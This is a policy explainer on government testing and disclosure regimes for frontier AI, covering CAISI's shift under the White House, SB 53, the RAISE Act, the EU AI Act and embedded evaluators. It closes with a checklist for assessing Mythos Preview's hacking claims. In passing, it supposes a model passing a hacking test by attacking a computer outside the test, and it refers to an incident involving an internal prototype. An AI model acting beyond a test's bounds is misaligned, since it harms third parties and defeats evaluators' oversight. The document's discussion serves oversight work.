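CAISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements from 2024. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

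A month later, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models for other agencies. The halt may have been partial or temporary, since the GLM-5.2 report contains financial data from 17 July. But legislators who had relied on CAISI's public reports now had less to compare with what companies told them.

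#### A framework that the public can't read

The executive order led to a voluntary framework, which the White House presented to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies on 4 August. A developer can submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it. The government reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready for launch, which would reduce the risk of testing a much weaker version, as happened with Mythos. But companies don't have to submit anything, and a review before release wouldn't cover a model that a company never meant to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

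The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington. The executive order lets the head of the NSA decide which models are covered, using benchmarks that may be classified.

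There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A hostile government could use a classified hacking test to learn what American agencies consider dangerous, and a company could train its model to pass a published test. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know which companies take part, what sort of models qualify or what happens after a bad result. Without this information, neither supporters nor opponents of stricter rules can check how the government applies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, complained that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

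The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to produce key documents anyway.

#### Reporting to the White House

In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

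In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, having lost one director within days of his appointment in April and his successor within a few months. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes critics' concern that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

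The White House has already stopped some publications, though there is no public evidence that it has changed a test result. An evaluator's independence matters most when its findings are inconvenient. An official who hears that CAISSI has cleared a model should ask to see the written findings. If they are classified, she should ask whether somebody with a clearance and no stake in the release has read them.

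### What developers must report

Evaluators can test only the models they know about, but disclosure laws can help officials learn about incidents and internal systems that evaluators never see. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

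Kwon and Casper compared these laws as they stood in January 2026. The table adds the European Commission's later enforcement measures.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |
| Safety plan | Developer reviews its own plan every year | Developer reviews its own plan every year | Developer keeps a safety framework and reassesses after "material" changes |
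| Finding the developers | No register | Developers must register | No need to register internal systems |
| Employees who speak up | Protection for some employees | No protection | Confidential reporting tool |

The deadlines would correct one error, the assumption that nothing has gone wrong because nobody has reported anything. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and reported it on 10 September. A 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. But a report under either limit would have gone to an American state government, which would then have had to tell Australia. It is also uncertain whether the breach was serious enough for the deadlines to apply.

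Companies also have some control over when their legal duties apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't define terms such as "extensively", which help determine when a model's internal use triggers duties. Under the EU's rules, the developer decides which changes are material enough to require a new assessment. That decision can matter as much as the original assessment, since Mythos improved a great deal between two versions with the same name.

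The EU has the strongest means of checking what companies report. The European Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, fine the company, or cut off its access to the European market. But its monitoring team is small. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to its AI Office in July to monitor companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. They also work on sexually explicit fakes and the labelling of AI-generated images, so only some of their time will go to frontier models.

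### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside companies

Outside evaluators can learn more if they work inside a company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could examine internal models and records of what agents did, which officials don't see in briefings.

The records matter because an AI system can reach a good final result by a bad method. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct won't notice a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Checking only the result would also miss that a model passed a hacking test by attacking a computer outside the test.

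But companies can limit these evaluators' access or end the arrangement. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident, although its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. An embedded evaluator might have noticed those signs in May, but that would have helped officials only if she had been free to tell them. Before relying on such an evaluator, an official should find out who pays her, which records she can open, and whether she can report a problem to the government without the company's permission.

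Employees can report problems that evaluators and regulators haven't thought to look for. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much risky behaviour in AI development is legal. CSET therefore proposes a secure line to a government body for employees whose company breaks its public commitments on safety or threatens national security. It also suggests that paying whistleblowers may be appropriate, because their careers are likely to suffer.

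Payments could also attract weak or mistaken reports, and an employee may know only part of what happened. An official without technical staff can't judge an internal test report herself, but she can pass it to an evaluator. The evaluator can do much more with a tip that names a particular test and date than with a general warning.

CSET also wants legal protection for outside researchers, so that companies can't suspend their accounts or sue them for useful safety tests. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but GAO had already finished its chatbot tests. A university researcher who lost her account halfway through a project might have to abandon it.

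### The price of checking, and the evaluators' interests

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Split evenly among the five companies with testing agreements, that would be $2 million each, while a leading model can cost hundreds of millions to develop. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, but a company also benefits when it can tell customers that the government has tested its model.

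Checks would still take time with a larger budget. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and the leading companies released several new models during that time. AISI was much quicker with Mythos because it got access before the release. But a quick test is more likely to miss something, so officials facing an urgent decision may have to act on early results and revise the decision when better ones arrive.

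Evaluators have their own interests too. A government institute can more easily justify its budget if models look dangerous. A private evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Agreement between evaluators with different interests is therefore more convincing than praise from one of them.

Even then, the evaluators may use some of the same data. Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, including AISI's, and some of the scores come from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the benchmarks is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 100% on it. An official who counted AISI and Epoch as two confirmations would count some results twice.

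### One hour and no technical staff

An official can use these checks without understanding how a model works. Suppose a legislator's aide has an hour to assess Anthropic's April 2026 claim that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. She can spend ten minutes writing the claim in one sentence and sending the company her questions, then half an hour looking for outside tests, and the rest writing her note. The table lists eight questions and what she could have found by mid-June.

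| Question | Error it catches | Answer for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and which version does it describe? | Treating two abilities or two versions as one | Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and some tests used a weaker version |
| How many attempts did the model have, and how many succeeded? | Mistaking one success for a reliable ability | 3 of 10 in AISI's 32-step attack, later 6 of 10 |
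| Which harness did the testers use, and how much computing? | Mistaking the effect of the set-up for the model's ability | AISI's own set-up, with up to 100 million tokens; AISI expects more would help |
| Compared with what? | Mistaking a strong result for a new one | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, against 22 for the early version of Mythos |
| Who else has tested it? | Counting repetition as confirmation | AISI, and companies that used Mythos on their own software |
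| What failed? | Seeing only the successes | It found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program |
| How did the test differ from real use? | Applying a result where it may not hold | AISI's network had no active defenders |
| What does the company gain if we believe it? | Trusting or discounting everything it says | Demand and influence, though restricting the model also cost it sales |

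The first question is worth asking even if she has no time for the others, because the evidence for the two skills is quite different. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws is well supported. Epoch AI found Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos to secure their software. Somebody would have to give an older model the same budget and software to separate the two effects.

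The test on curl, a program for transferring data, comes closest to comparing Mythos with earlier AI tools, because curl's developers had reportedly already used several to check it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But one unusually well-checked program is a poor guide to the average company's software. Companies such as Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business were more impressed, but they were Anthropic's partners in the programme, so the aide should give their praise somewhat less weight than AISI's results.

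Her note could read: "Mythos is much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into an attack. It is very good at finding flaws, but we don't know how much better it is than older models with the same budget. In a British government test, it sometimes took over a poorly defended network by itself once it was inside. Nobody has published a test against a well-defended one."

This is enough to justify advising agencies to fix known flaws faster, since that would be worth doing even if Mythos were only slightly better than its predecessors. If the legislator is considering a ban or an export control, the aide should first ask AISI or the NSA whether they have tested Mythos against defended networks, and whether an older model with the same budget could do the same.
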